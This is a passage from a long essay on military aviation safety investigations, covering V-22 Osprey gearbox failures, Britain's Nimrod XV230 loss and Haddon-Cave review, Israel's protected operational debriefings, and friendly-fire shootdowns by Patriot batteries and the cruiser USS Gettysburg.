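On 16 August 2022 Lieutenant General Jim Slife, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, grounded all 52 of the command's Ospreys after two clutch events in six weeks. Breaking Defense's *Air Force Special Operations Command grounds CV-22 Ospreys due to safety issue* (2022) reported that the command could not tell whether the cause was a mechanical, design or software problem, and that it acknowledged a crew might lose control.

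Two days later the Marine Corps announced that it would keep flying its Ospreys. According to Military Times (2022), it told reporters that all its crews knew about the problem and had trained for it, and that none of its clutch incidents had injured anyone. Marines often take off from ships, where they can hover over the water and check their gauges before flying on, whereas Air Force crews may have to leave a landing zone quickly because of dust or enemy fire.

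The accident figures gave only weak support for treating the two fleets differently. Marine Ospreys had ten events in about 533,000 flight hours, or one every 53,000 hours. Air Force Ospreys had the other five in roughly 147,000 hours, or one every 29,000. If both fleets faced the same risk, there would be about a one-in-five chance of the Air Force having five or more of the fifteen events. Checks during a hover also would not have saved the crew in California, because their aircraft's clutches failed well after takeoff.

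The Marines also said they had flown those 533,000 hours without a catastrophe from this hazard, according to Flying. The hazard had killed five Marines ten weeks earlier. The Corps could not have been sure of that, since its engineers did not finish their analysis until March 2023. But it knew it had an unexplained fatal crash, which was a good reason not to cite its record as reassurance.

The Air Force's caution did not last long either. It resumed flying on 2 September without a mechanical fix, relying on training and extra care in the conditions where clutches slipped most often. But the grounding made the problem public, and the command began considering new quills for its whole fleet while the Marines and Navy were still undecided, according to Aviation Week's *Gearbox Issue’s Root Cause Elusive As USAF Investigates V-22 Crashes*.

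In February 2023 all three services grounded aircraft whose quills had flown more than 800 hours until they replaced the part. Analysts had noticed that the clutch events occurred on quills with more hours than that. The two quills in the California aircraft had flown 2,437 and 2,007 hours. The programme office claimed that replacing the quills cut the risk by more than 99%. Fifteen events are too few to distinguish a 99% reduction from a 95% one. But the limit seems to have worked, since the Navy's later review found that events had continued until the services imposed it.

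When Major General Bradford Gering accepted the investigation's results in March 2023, he wrote that the root cause of the clutch slips remained unknown. The services could therefore act without understanding the cause, but they needed a list of the failed quills and their ages, which they could have started in 2010. If half of all Osprey flying was on quills past 800 hours, and if age made no difference, five events in a row on old quills would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). An analyst who chooses the cut-off after seeing the data will find such patterns too easily, but five events would have justified a closer look.

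### The gears that cracked off Japan

On 29 November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. The clutches were undamaged. A gear in the left gearbox had broken, most likely because of an inclusion, a speck of impurity in the steel where a crack can start.

Inclusions had cracked Osprey gears in 22 cases since 2006, three of them catastrophic failures, according to the Navy review described in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). The Air Current found ten in-flight failures from the same defect in the decade before the crash. Bell Boeing and the programme office had analysed the defect, but pilots did not get the information. The programme office formally accepted the overall risk only in March 2024, four months after the crash.

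This knowledge could have affected what the crew did. They received six gearbox warnings during the flight, and the Air Force gave the pilot's decision to keep flying as one of the crash's two causes. Its investigators also found that nobody had changed crews' training on how to respond to such warnings, according to Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay*. The programme office did not always explain how serious the danger was when it introduced precautions. Gearbox trouble was also fairly common, and the services had removed 609 gearboxes for repair in ten years, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Weak spots in metal may have led to fatal Osprey crash*. Pilots who think a warning means an expensive repair may fly on to a convenient airfield, but they would have a much stronger reason to land if they knew that the gear could shatter.

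In November 2024 a gear with an inclusion failed on another Air Force Osprey, in New Mexico, and the crew landed safely. The programme had stricter landing rules by then, although one safe landing cannot prove that they were the reason. The programme then restricted aircraft with new gears, because most of these failures had come early in a gear's life. The clutches had failed when they were old, so replacing parts sooner would have reduced the risk of clutch failure but possibly increased the risk of gear failure. Finding either pattern required comparing failures across the whole fleet.

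### What the 2025 reviews found

Two reports on the Osprey became public on 12 December 2025, one from GAO and one from Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which is responsible for the Navy's aircraft programmes. NAVAIR had begun its review in September 2023, before the crash off Japan.

The clutch and gear problems were among twelve unresolved risks NAVAIR had for the Osprey, each of which could destroy an aircraft and would probably occur at least once in a million flight hours. No other Navy aircraft had as many risks of this kind. According to The Air Current, six of the twelve had already caused 74 events in flight, three of which were catastrophic. The other 71 gave the programme a chance to act before anybody died. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) reports that earlier reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had also produced recommendations,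 but nobody had tracked whether the services carried them out.

GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that 28 risks specific to the Osprey had gone unresolved for a median of about nine years. It also found that the services and the programme office did not routinely share hazard and accident reports with units in other services, held no joint meeting on emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025, and had unreliable records for parts that moved between services. Age limits on parts, such as the one on the clutch, depend on those records. In early 2024 a NAVAIR review of logbooks found more than 40 safety-critical components in use past their age limits.

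Some officers told GAO how they got around the official channels. A Marine officer relied on "underground" exchanges with other services, and an Air Force officer asked friends in other units because accident investigations were "a can of worms" that could involve lawyers and delays. A Navy officer who wanted Air Force information had to go through both services' safety centres. The rules on privileged safety information allow sharing within the military, but someone has to know the information exists and ask for it.

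Responsibility was split so that no one was responsible for some dangers. Osprey units had named maintenance workloads and inexperienced crews among their top safety concerns. *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Moldafsky, 2026), reports that the programme office ruled these concerns out of scope because each service manages its own people. NAVAIR added that the three services differed in their missions, priorities and tolerance of risk, so the office could not make them all adopt the same safety measure.

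The services could argue that the Osprey's overall safety record was about average. The Marine investigators calculated a rate of 3.16 of the most serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours over ten years, almost the same as the 3.1 for Marine aviation as a whole. Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, likewise argues that the Osprey's long-run record is near the middle for American military aircraft, and blames thin resources, weaker training and overstretched maintenance for rising accident rates across several fleets. But an average record does not excuse leaving a known fault in place. GAO also counted the next most serious class of accident, and found that the combined Marine rate rose from 8.58 before 2023 to 13.93 in 2023 and 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that programme staff attributed the Osprey's high rates partly to its expensive parts, since costly damage puts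 an accident in a higher class. That could explain a high rate, but less easily the increase.

### How much secrecy mattered

Secrecy contributed very little to the California crash. Marine pilots, maintainers and engineers knew about the clutch problem. The public learned of it only in August 2022, and the victims' families learned only in July 2023 that it had caused the crash. In February 2023, according to Janes, the programme office withheld the 800-hour limit and the number of grounded aircraft, citing operational security. An enemy could have used the number of grounded aircraft to estimate how many Ospreys were available. The hour limit would have been much less useful to an enemy, and the Marines published it five months later.

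The main failure in California was that the services had grown used to the risk. Each safe landing made training seem adequate, much as near misses had reassured Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers. Divided responsibility did less harm here and may even have helped, because a second service with less tolerance for the risk grounded its fleet and drew attention to the problem.

The failure to pass on information mattered much more in the crash off Japan. The programme office knew about the gears and the pilots did not, but the investigators do not describe a classification rule or legal privilege that stopped the office from telling them. The office managed the gearbox, each service managed its own training, and nobody had made sure that findings about the gearbox changed the training. Here too, people who knew about the defect had tolerated it for years. Accepting a familiar risk therefore deserves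 the most blame for the two crashes together, followed by divided responsibility. Formal restrictions on safety information deserve much less, though they made it harder for units in different services to help each other.

Repairs to the Osprey have been slow. In December 2025 a redesigned clutch assembly was still in component testing. The programme office expected the first gearboxes with a full set of purer steel gears in January 2026, but the Navy's review projects that the whole gearbox fix will not be complete until 2034. An internal assessment from 2024 estimated that the new steel would prevent about 85% of failures caused by inclusions in the steel, which would still leave the risk in the serious category. NAVAIR says that the Osprey is airworthy under its current controls, and it now has the programme brief crews every year on open risks and how they are being addressed. The Defense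 Department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, including regular joint meetings and a process for sending hazard reports to every service's Osprey units, but GAO still listed all five as open in July 2026.

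## Britain after the Nimrod loss, and Israel's protected debriefings

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan about 90 seconds after refuelling in flight. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, XV230 exploded near Kandahar, killing all 14 people aboard. As with the Osprey, the service had tolerated signs of the fault for years. Britain responded by encouraging people to report errors and by publishing its inquiries. Israel instead tries to get candid accounts through a law that keeps what soldiers say about an operation out of court.

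### A hot pipe beside the fuel

Troops held the crash site for less than a day before fighting nearby forced them to leave, and most of the wreckage then disappeared. But they had recovered the data recorder and part of a tape of the crew's conversation, according to a statement by the defence secretary, Des Browne, in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007). An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded from these and from photographs that escaping fuel had probably touched a pipe carrying hot air from the engines.

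Browne then asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine the wider causes. After a two-year inquiry, Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which traced the danger to three design changes. The manufacturers had fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, extended it to a cooling unit in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

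Several warnings preceded the crash. Nimrods leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and in the mid-1980s flight tests of a radar version revealed a risk of fuel reaching the hot pipe. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF had taken no corrective action on the version that later crashed, and that the RAF itself called this "particularly disturbing".

In 1998 an RAF review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as ever with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", according to Haddon-Cave's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* (2009), a chapter of his review. When he visited the Nimrods' base ten years later, junior staff told him many of the same things.

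The clearest warning came in November 2004, when technicians checking another Nimrod, XV227, after a flight found that part of the hot-air ducting had failed. A local inquiry blamed corrosion and recommended new ducts for the whole fleet, which the RAF eventually fitted, according to a minister's answer copied in *Nimrod Information*, a post on a pilots' forum. This dealt with the corroded part, but nobody asked what a hot duct might do to the fuel system beside it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a former safety regulator, explains that the ministry treated such incidents as one-offs. The ministry also did not connect fuel leaks on Harrier and Tornado jets with the Nimrod.

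Secrecy did not stop crews from mentioning the fuel leaks they saw, but the RAF did not track how often or where leaks happened. From November 2006, two months after the crash, it required crews to report every leak. They reported more than 300 in about two years, or one every two or three days, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod fuel leaks exceed 300 mark*. The old aircraft may have been leaking more by then, but nobody could tell without earlier records.

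### The safety case

New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for each type of military aircraft. A safety case is a document that identifies the hazards that could destroy the aircraft and shows how the operator controls them. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

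Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". His summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organizations failed to address the fire hazard. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one involving the hot pipe, and deliberately did not tell the ministry how much work remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully and rated the pipe a "tolerable" risk, although XV227's duct had ruptured only months before the team finished.

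Everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganization, which had distracted the ministry from the safety of its aircraft. One former senior officer told him that getting promoted had once required keeping aircraft safe to fly, but that by 2004 it required controlling budgets.

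Haddon-Cave recommended a reporting culture, in which people readily admit errors and near misses, and a just culture to protect them. He also wanted people to ask awkward questions. In a later speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he called this questioning culture the most important part, because questions counter assumptions.

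Haddon-Cave's review also criticized ten people by name, including two former heads of defence logistics. This was compatible with the just culture he had in mind, which was never meant to be free of blame. The ten were managers who had neglected safety work, not technicians who had admitted a mistake. Still, an engineer who read the review could reasonably have concluded that signing a safety document had become riskier.

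### What Britain built

The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. In a December statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) particularly welcomed the plan for an independent aviation regulator under a three-star officer. The Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010, and a joint accident investigation branch replaced teams drawn mainly from the service whose aircraft had crashed. Since 2015 both functions have belonged to the Defence Safety Authority, which also regulates safety on land and at sea.

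The investigation branch examines near misses as well as accidents, and does not assign blame. After a death or serious injury, it supports a service inquiry, a formal panel whose report the ministry usually publishes. The government's online index, *Service inquiry*, lists reports on the crash of a Watchkeeper drone, an accident involving two Tornado jets over the Moray Firth, and the death of a Royal Marine on an endurance march. British readers can often see the safety investigation itself, whereas the US keeps its safety board's reasoning privileged and publishes a separate accountability report.

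RAF personnel filed 10 reports in 2008 under the old system for reporting maintenance and other errors. In the year after Haddon-Cave's review, they filed more than 1,000 under the new system. The number then grew by about 10% a year until at least 2016. Nearly all of the increase must have come from people becoming more willing or able to report mistakes, since the RAF did not start making a hundred times as many.

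It is much harder to tell whether flying became safer. The RAF retired this version of the Nimrod in 2010, so the fleet cannot be used to test this. At RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire, an engineer who had served in the RAF for 24 years interviewed 30 people in 2011 and 21 in 2016. Most thought the organization was safer, but they also described too many overlapping reporting systems and too few people to analyse the reports. In 2011 many still expected the RAF to look for someone to blame when something went wrong, and by 2016 a single high-profile case had set trust back considerably. The interviewees were volunteers talking to someone from their own service, but their criticisms suggest they were not trying to flatter it.

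The reports and inquiries have also produced more recommendations than the ministry has carried out. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) counted 490 still open, down from 543 a year earlier. The ministry closed 206 during the year and received 193 new ones. Those figures would leave 530 open, so changes in how officials counted may account for most of the drop. At 206 a year, clearing the 490 would take more than two years even with no new recommendations.

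### A regulator inside the ministry

The regulator's independence is limited. The Defence Secretary issues its charter, a serving air marshal runs it, and its web page states that it "is part of the Ministry of Defence". The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025 to March 2026* claims only "operational independence" for it. The people who fly the aircraft don't direct its findings, but it shares a minister and a budget with them.

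The authority has nonetheless published criticisms of the ministry that a captive regulator would probably have left out. In its 2025 report, the authority complained that the main safety committee marked many actions "closed without comment" and lacked the money or power to change much. It also found that the ministry had begun a compulsory safety assessment of a major reorganization less than a month before the first phase ended, too late to influence it.

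The Nimrod review is evidence that a critic can be independent while working inside the ministry. Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked in ministry offices and used some ministry staff, yet according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, his conclusions left no doubt about his independence. But he was an outsider conducting a single review. A serving officer who regulates the forces may later need another post in them, and even a fearless regulator cannot order the Treasury to pay for repairs.

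The arrangement is least convincing for nuclear safety. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator belongs to the same authority and oversees submarine reactors and nuclear weapons, some of which are exempt from the civil law on nuclear safety. After a long freedom of information dispute, the ministry published the regulator's annual reports for ten years, up to the 2014-15 report, according to The Herald's *Trident nuclear safety ratings kept secret*. One of these frank reports listed 11 "potentially significant risks" at military nuclear sites, and another warned that tired crews could cause hazards when moving warheads by road.

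In 2017 the ministry stopped publishing them, the same year the Pentagon stopped releasing inspection results for American nuclear bases. A minister told Parliament that publishing them would harm national security but that keeping them secret did not prevent independent assessment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*. The following year the ministry refused to release even the overall ratings, according to The Ferret's *MoD keeps Trident's official safety assessments secret*.

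As with the American inspection grades, an enemy would learn little from an overall rating, and the authority publishes such ratings for the Navy, the Army and the RAF every year. The Ferret reported that the ministry also declined to give its full reasons because they might "prejudice relations between the UK and Scottish governments". The submarines are based in Scotland, whose government opposes nuclear weapons, so officials seem to have been worried about political embarrassment as well as foreign spies. Nick Harvey, a former defence minister, gave evidence supporting a legal challenge to the secrecy, according to The Ferret's *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report*.

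The regulator can still report problems to ministers, who have the power to act. But ministers can ignore the warnings more easily because no journalist or member of Parliament can ask why the same problem appears every year. The authority's 2023-24 report listed an annex on nuclear safety marked "Limited Distribution". The contents page of the next year's report does not list one.

### Israel's debriefing law

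When an Israeli patrol is ambushed, or shoots the wrong person, its unit holds an operational debriefing to work out what happened. Section 539A of the Military Justice Law protects what soldiers say there. In May 2002 Colonel Daniel Reisner, who headed the army's international law department, told Human Rights Watch that the information could never be used in court or released, except for war crimes. The army wanted soldiers to tell the truth "not only for investigations, but also for operational purposes".

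The American safety privilege mostly protects people who witness an accident, while the Israeli law also covers accounts of combat decisions, such as why a commander ordered a strike. As an exception to the Israeli protection, the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, can read a debriefing and order a criminal investigation because of it.

| Who | What they may do with the debriefing |
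|---|---|
| Commanders | Change tactics and training, and remove officers from their posts |
| Military Advocate General | Read it when deciding whether to open a criminal investigation |
| Military police | Nothing; they must collect their own evidence |
| Courts | Consider it only if someone is on trial for lying in the debriefing or hiding facts from it |

A soldier's admission that he fired at a car without a clear target can therefore trigger an investigation, but prosecutors need other evidence to convict him. This is more protection than a suspect gets in an ordinary police interview, but it is less than it sounds for a career officer, who has more to fear than a court.

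The army's argument for the law is strong where the next patrol faces the same danger. A commander needs to know within hours why soldiers misidentified a target, and soldiers told to wait for a lawyer will not explain it that quickly. But the army also came to use debriefings to decide which cases deserved a criminal investigation. Reisner said that in September 2000, at the start of the second Palestinian uprising, the army stopped automatically opening a criminal investigation for every allegation. Serious allegations still went straight to investigators, and less clear ones went to the unit's debriefing first. This is a problem because an allegation often looks serious only after someone independent has examined it, and the unit that held the debriefing was the one under suspicion.

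### The Turkel Commission

In June 2010 the Israeli government appointed a commission under Jacob Turkel, a retired Supreme Court judge, after its forces killed activists aboard a flotilla heading for Gaza. The commission's second report, in February 2013, assessed how Israel investigates possible war crimes. It found that the system generally met international standards but made 18 recommendations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Attorney General to expand oversight of IDF's MAG on war crimes issues*.

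The Turkel commission's main criticism of the debriefings was that the army was using them for a purpose they were not designed for. Gurvitz's *The Turkel Committee report*, written for the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din, reports that the commission wanted to end the policy of tying criminal investigations to debriefings. The commission observed that a debriefing is nothing like a criminal investigation, and that the army was not following its own 2005 procedure for reporting Palestinian casualties. The commission wanted the Military Advocate General to decide within a few weeks whether to investigate, according to Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Turkel report confirms IDF can kill and injure with impunity*.

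A debriefing can damage a later prosecution. Soldiers who go over an incident together may settle on one shared version of it, even if nobody means to deceive. During the debriefing, the scene changes and witnesses leave. The police then question people who have already rehearsed their accounts, and they cannot check the new statements against the earlier ones because the law bars them from seeing the debriefing.

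JURIST's *Israel can improve war crimes investigations* (2013) reported that the commission recommended a separate fact-finding team to go to the scene and concentrate on the legal questions. The commission did not propose abolishing the debriefings. Commanders could still ask soldiers what had gone wrong, but with the new team in place, the army's lawyers would no longer have to rely on the answers.

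Israel had a practical reason to heed the commission's findings. The International Criminal Court is meant to act only where a country is unwilling or unable to investigate its own forces, so weak investigations at home make foreign ones more likely. Mandelblit (2013), in *The Second Turkel Commission Report*, discussed the findings in this light. Avichai Mandelblit was Military Advocate General until 2011. In April of that year, he ordered a military police investigation whenever soldiers killed a Palestinian in the occupied territories, although the army kept an exception for combat.

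The government announced two specialized military police units and gave the attorney general more oversight of the army's lawyers, but it rejected a time limit on indictments. The Jerusalem Post's *PM Secretary* reported the explanation of Mandelblit, by then the cabinet secretary, that war crimes cases are unusually complex and slow. He was right that investigators may need months to reach witnesses in Gaza, but that does not explain why an army lawyer should need months to decide whether to open an investigation.

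B'Tselem, another Israeli rights group, wrote in *Promoting Accountability* that the recommendations could transform the system if the government carried them out. In 2014 the army created a standing fact-finding mechanism, staffed by officers outside the chain of command of the units they examine.

### Since October 2023

The war in Gaza has tested these arrangements on a far larger scale. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen, a food charity. The fact-finding mechanism reported within days, and the army published a summary and dismissed two officers. This was much faster than a criminal investigation, and the public learned something about how the operators had misidentified the convoy. It also showed other officers that a protected inquiry could end a career within a week.

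On 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers near Rafah killed 15 rescue and aid workers, including paramedics. The army first said that the vehicles had approached without lights, but a video from a dead paramedic's phone showed that their lights were on. In April the army dismissed a deputy battalion commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report in the debriefing. Legal protection for debriefings had not been enough to get an accurate account from an officer who had a lot to lose, and the best evidence against that account came from outside the army.

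The army has also become more willing to publish some of its conclusions. In July 2024 it released its inquiry into the fighting at Kibbutz Be'eri on 7 October 2023, and in February 2025 it published summaries of its wider failures that day. These releases go well beyond what Reisner described in 2002, but the army chooses what to release and the testimony behind them stays closed.

The exception for war crimes still depends heavily on one officer, the Military Advocate General. In October 2025 Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi resigned from the post after admitting that she had approved the leak of a video connected with the alleged abuse of a Palestinian detainee by soldiers. She said she had been trying to counter attacks on the army's legal service. The political fury over prosecuting soldiers gives her successors a reason to hesitate before opening a debriefing and ordering an investigation.

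### Openness or confidentiality

Britain can show that its reports increased after 2009. Israel publishes no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether section 539A makes soldiers more candid. Israel's approach may still suit some events better. A tank crew discussing how it was ambushed has good reason not to want the discussion published while the enemy is still nearby.

The two countries also protect different kinds of admission. When a British mechanic admits leaving a coupling loose, the people at risk are mostly colleagues, who benefit when the mechanic speaks freely. When a soldier explains why a family's car came under fire, the family may want a prosecution, and the soldier's account may be the best evidence. Confidentiality harms the victims much more in the second case. A separate investigation that starts at once, as Turkel proposed, would reduce that harm without ending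 the debriefings.

Britain has been much less open about its conduct in combat than about its crashes. Haddon-Cave, by then a senior judge, went on to chair a public inquiry into whether British special forces unlawfully killed people in Afghanistan between 2010 and 2013, and whether the military police investigated properly. He has heard much of the evidence in private.

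## Friendly fire by automated air defences, from Patriot to USS Gettysburg

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. In 2024, a US Navy cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, fired at two American jets returning to their aircraft carrier, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. In both cases, some people already knew that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft was unreliable. Anyone who investigates such an accident has to explain how the weapon picks its targets, and that explanation would be valuable to an enemy.

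### How Patriot picks a target

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar follows an object, its computer classifies the object by its flight path and other signs, and a crew in a control station watches the result. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode brings Patriot close to being an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it.

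John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army kept using it.

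A friendly aircraft's main protection is identification friend or foe, or IFF. The battery sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The lack of a reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, but it removes a reason to hold fire.

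Even rare IFF failures matter when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in thirty days of war, and nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots engaged. Suppose that one flight in 100 failed to answer an IFF query at the wrong moment, and one in 100 briefly flew like a missile. If the two were unrelated, about four friendly aircraft would have looked like missiles (41,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), compared with nine real missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the war.

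### Iraq, March and April 2003

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on 22 March. As the aircraft began to descend, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer their IFF signal, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

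The crew had little other information about nearby aircraft. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says that the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, so the codes might not have helped. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know they had a problem. If the battery had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

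Within days, another Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on its radar.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before anything fired, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April a radar tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error analysts later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Register (2004) reported that two Patriots hit the jet and killed White instantly.

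The standby rule was an attempt to learn from the first shootdown, but it contributed to the second. This fits Perrow's warning that an added safety device can interact with the rest of the system, because the rule worked only if the person giving the order remembered which mode the batteries were in. There was also at least one near miss. The Register quotes a witness who saw a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a control station shouting "Don't shoot!"

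An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had followed their training. The substitution test from the first section supports his view, since another officer with the same training could easily have given the same order. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in the campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

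### What people knew before the war

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq. It called this "not exactly a surprise", because the same thing had happened in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never gained enough support to be fixed properly. An exercise in which a transponder does not reply and nobody fires is a near miss, so the armed forces evidently had many near misses to learn from.

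Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley's team had found its algorithms too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Stories of close calls with friendly aircraft emerged from the 1991 war, but nobody died in them, they remained anecdotes, and the Army came home very pleased with Patriot. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, and repeatedly raised the subject with the people who developed the system and its training, without success. The Army later gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Later tests produced some of the same kinds of incident that would occur in Iraq.

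After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the investigating team told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. This is Hawley's own account of being proved right, and he did not publish the paper until 2005, so outsiders could not compare the original with later events. He also says researchers like him can predict what kinds of error will happen, but not when or how many. Still, the Board's finding about the exercises independently supports part of his story.

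Hawley spoke directly to the people who ran Patriot, and neither account suggests that classification kept the warnings from them. They had just watched the system succeed in a war, and found that more convincing than a psychologist's reading of research on automation.

General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how anyone could be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley answers that people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, so an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

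### Two countries' reports on one shootdown

On 14 May 2004, Britain published a six-page summary of its inquiry. The inquiry blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and the American battery's isolation, training and rules for firing. The Patriot's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many types from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The inquiry also found that routes home had been planned without taking account of where the Patriots were. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

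On the same day, US Central Command, which ran the war, announced that its own investigation had found that the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both countries agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but the British also questioned whether the rules were adequate.

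The British ministry also published only a summary of its inquiry, and later explained that it would release no further details at the request of the families of Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams. The inquiry had taken a year. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee attributes the delay to a study of the transponder and to difficulty in getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read. Otherwise, investigators on both sides had shared information openly, and the RAF board had seen statements from American witnesses.

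The Defense Science Board finished its work in June 2004 and released a summary in January 2005. The summary's main text is about three pages long, and the full report is classified. The summary openly describes broad failures, such as weak links between air-defence systems and software better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. But it leaves out the order to ready the launchers, which Hawley described in 2017. A pilot's family or another country's air-defence officers would have needed to know about that order to understand White's death.

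### Gettysburg's two missiles

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was responsible for air defence in the group of ships around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. In December 2024 the group was in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships with drones and missiles. On the evening of 21 December the *Truman* launched strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

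Jets were returning to land in the early hours of 22 December, local time, while the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew track aircraft and control weapons, was changing shifts. The ship had reduced its radar coverage because a helicopter was landing on it, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. When two F/A-18s appeared on their screens as "unknown", they concluded that the jets were cruise missiles.

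At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, according to the investigation, the *Gettysburg* fired at the first jet, a tanker that had just refuelled the second. The tanker's two crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected moments before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. About a minute later the cruiser fired at the second jet. Its crew accelerated and had their hands on the ejection handle when they saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

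Meanwhile, a voice on the radio had called, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a missile. Yet the officer on watch didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The admiral had about a minute to do so. A quicker cease-fire order would more plausibly have protected the third jet than prevented the second shot. The third jet survived only because the cruiser held its fire.

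### Why the crew misread their screens

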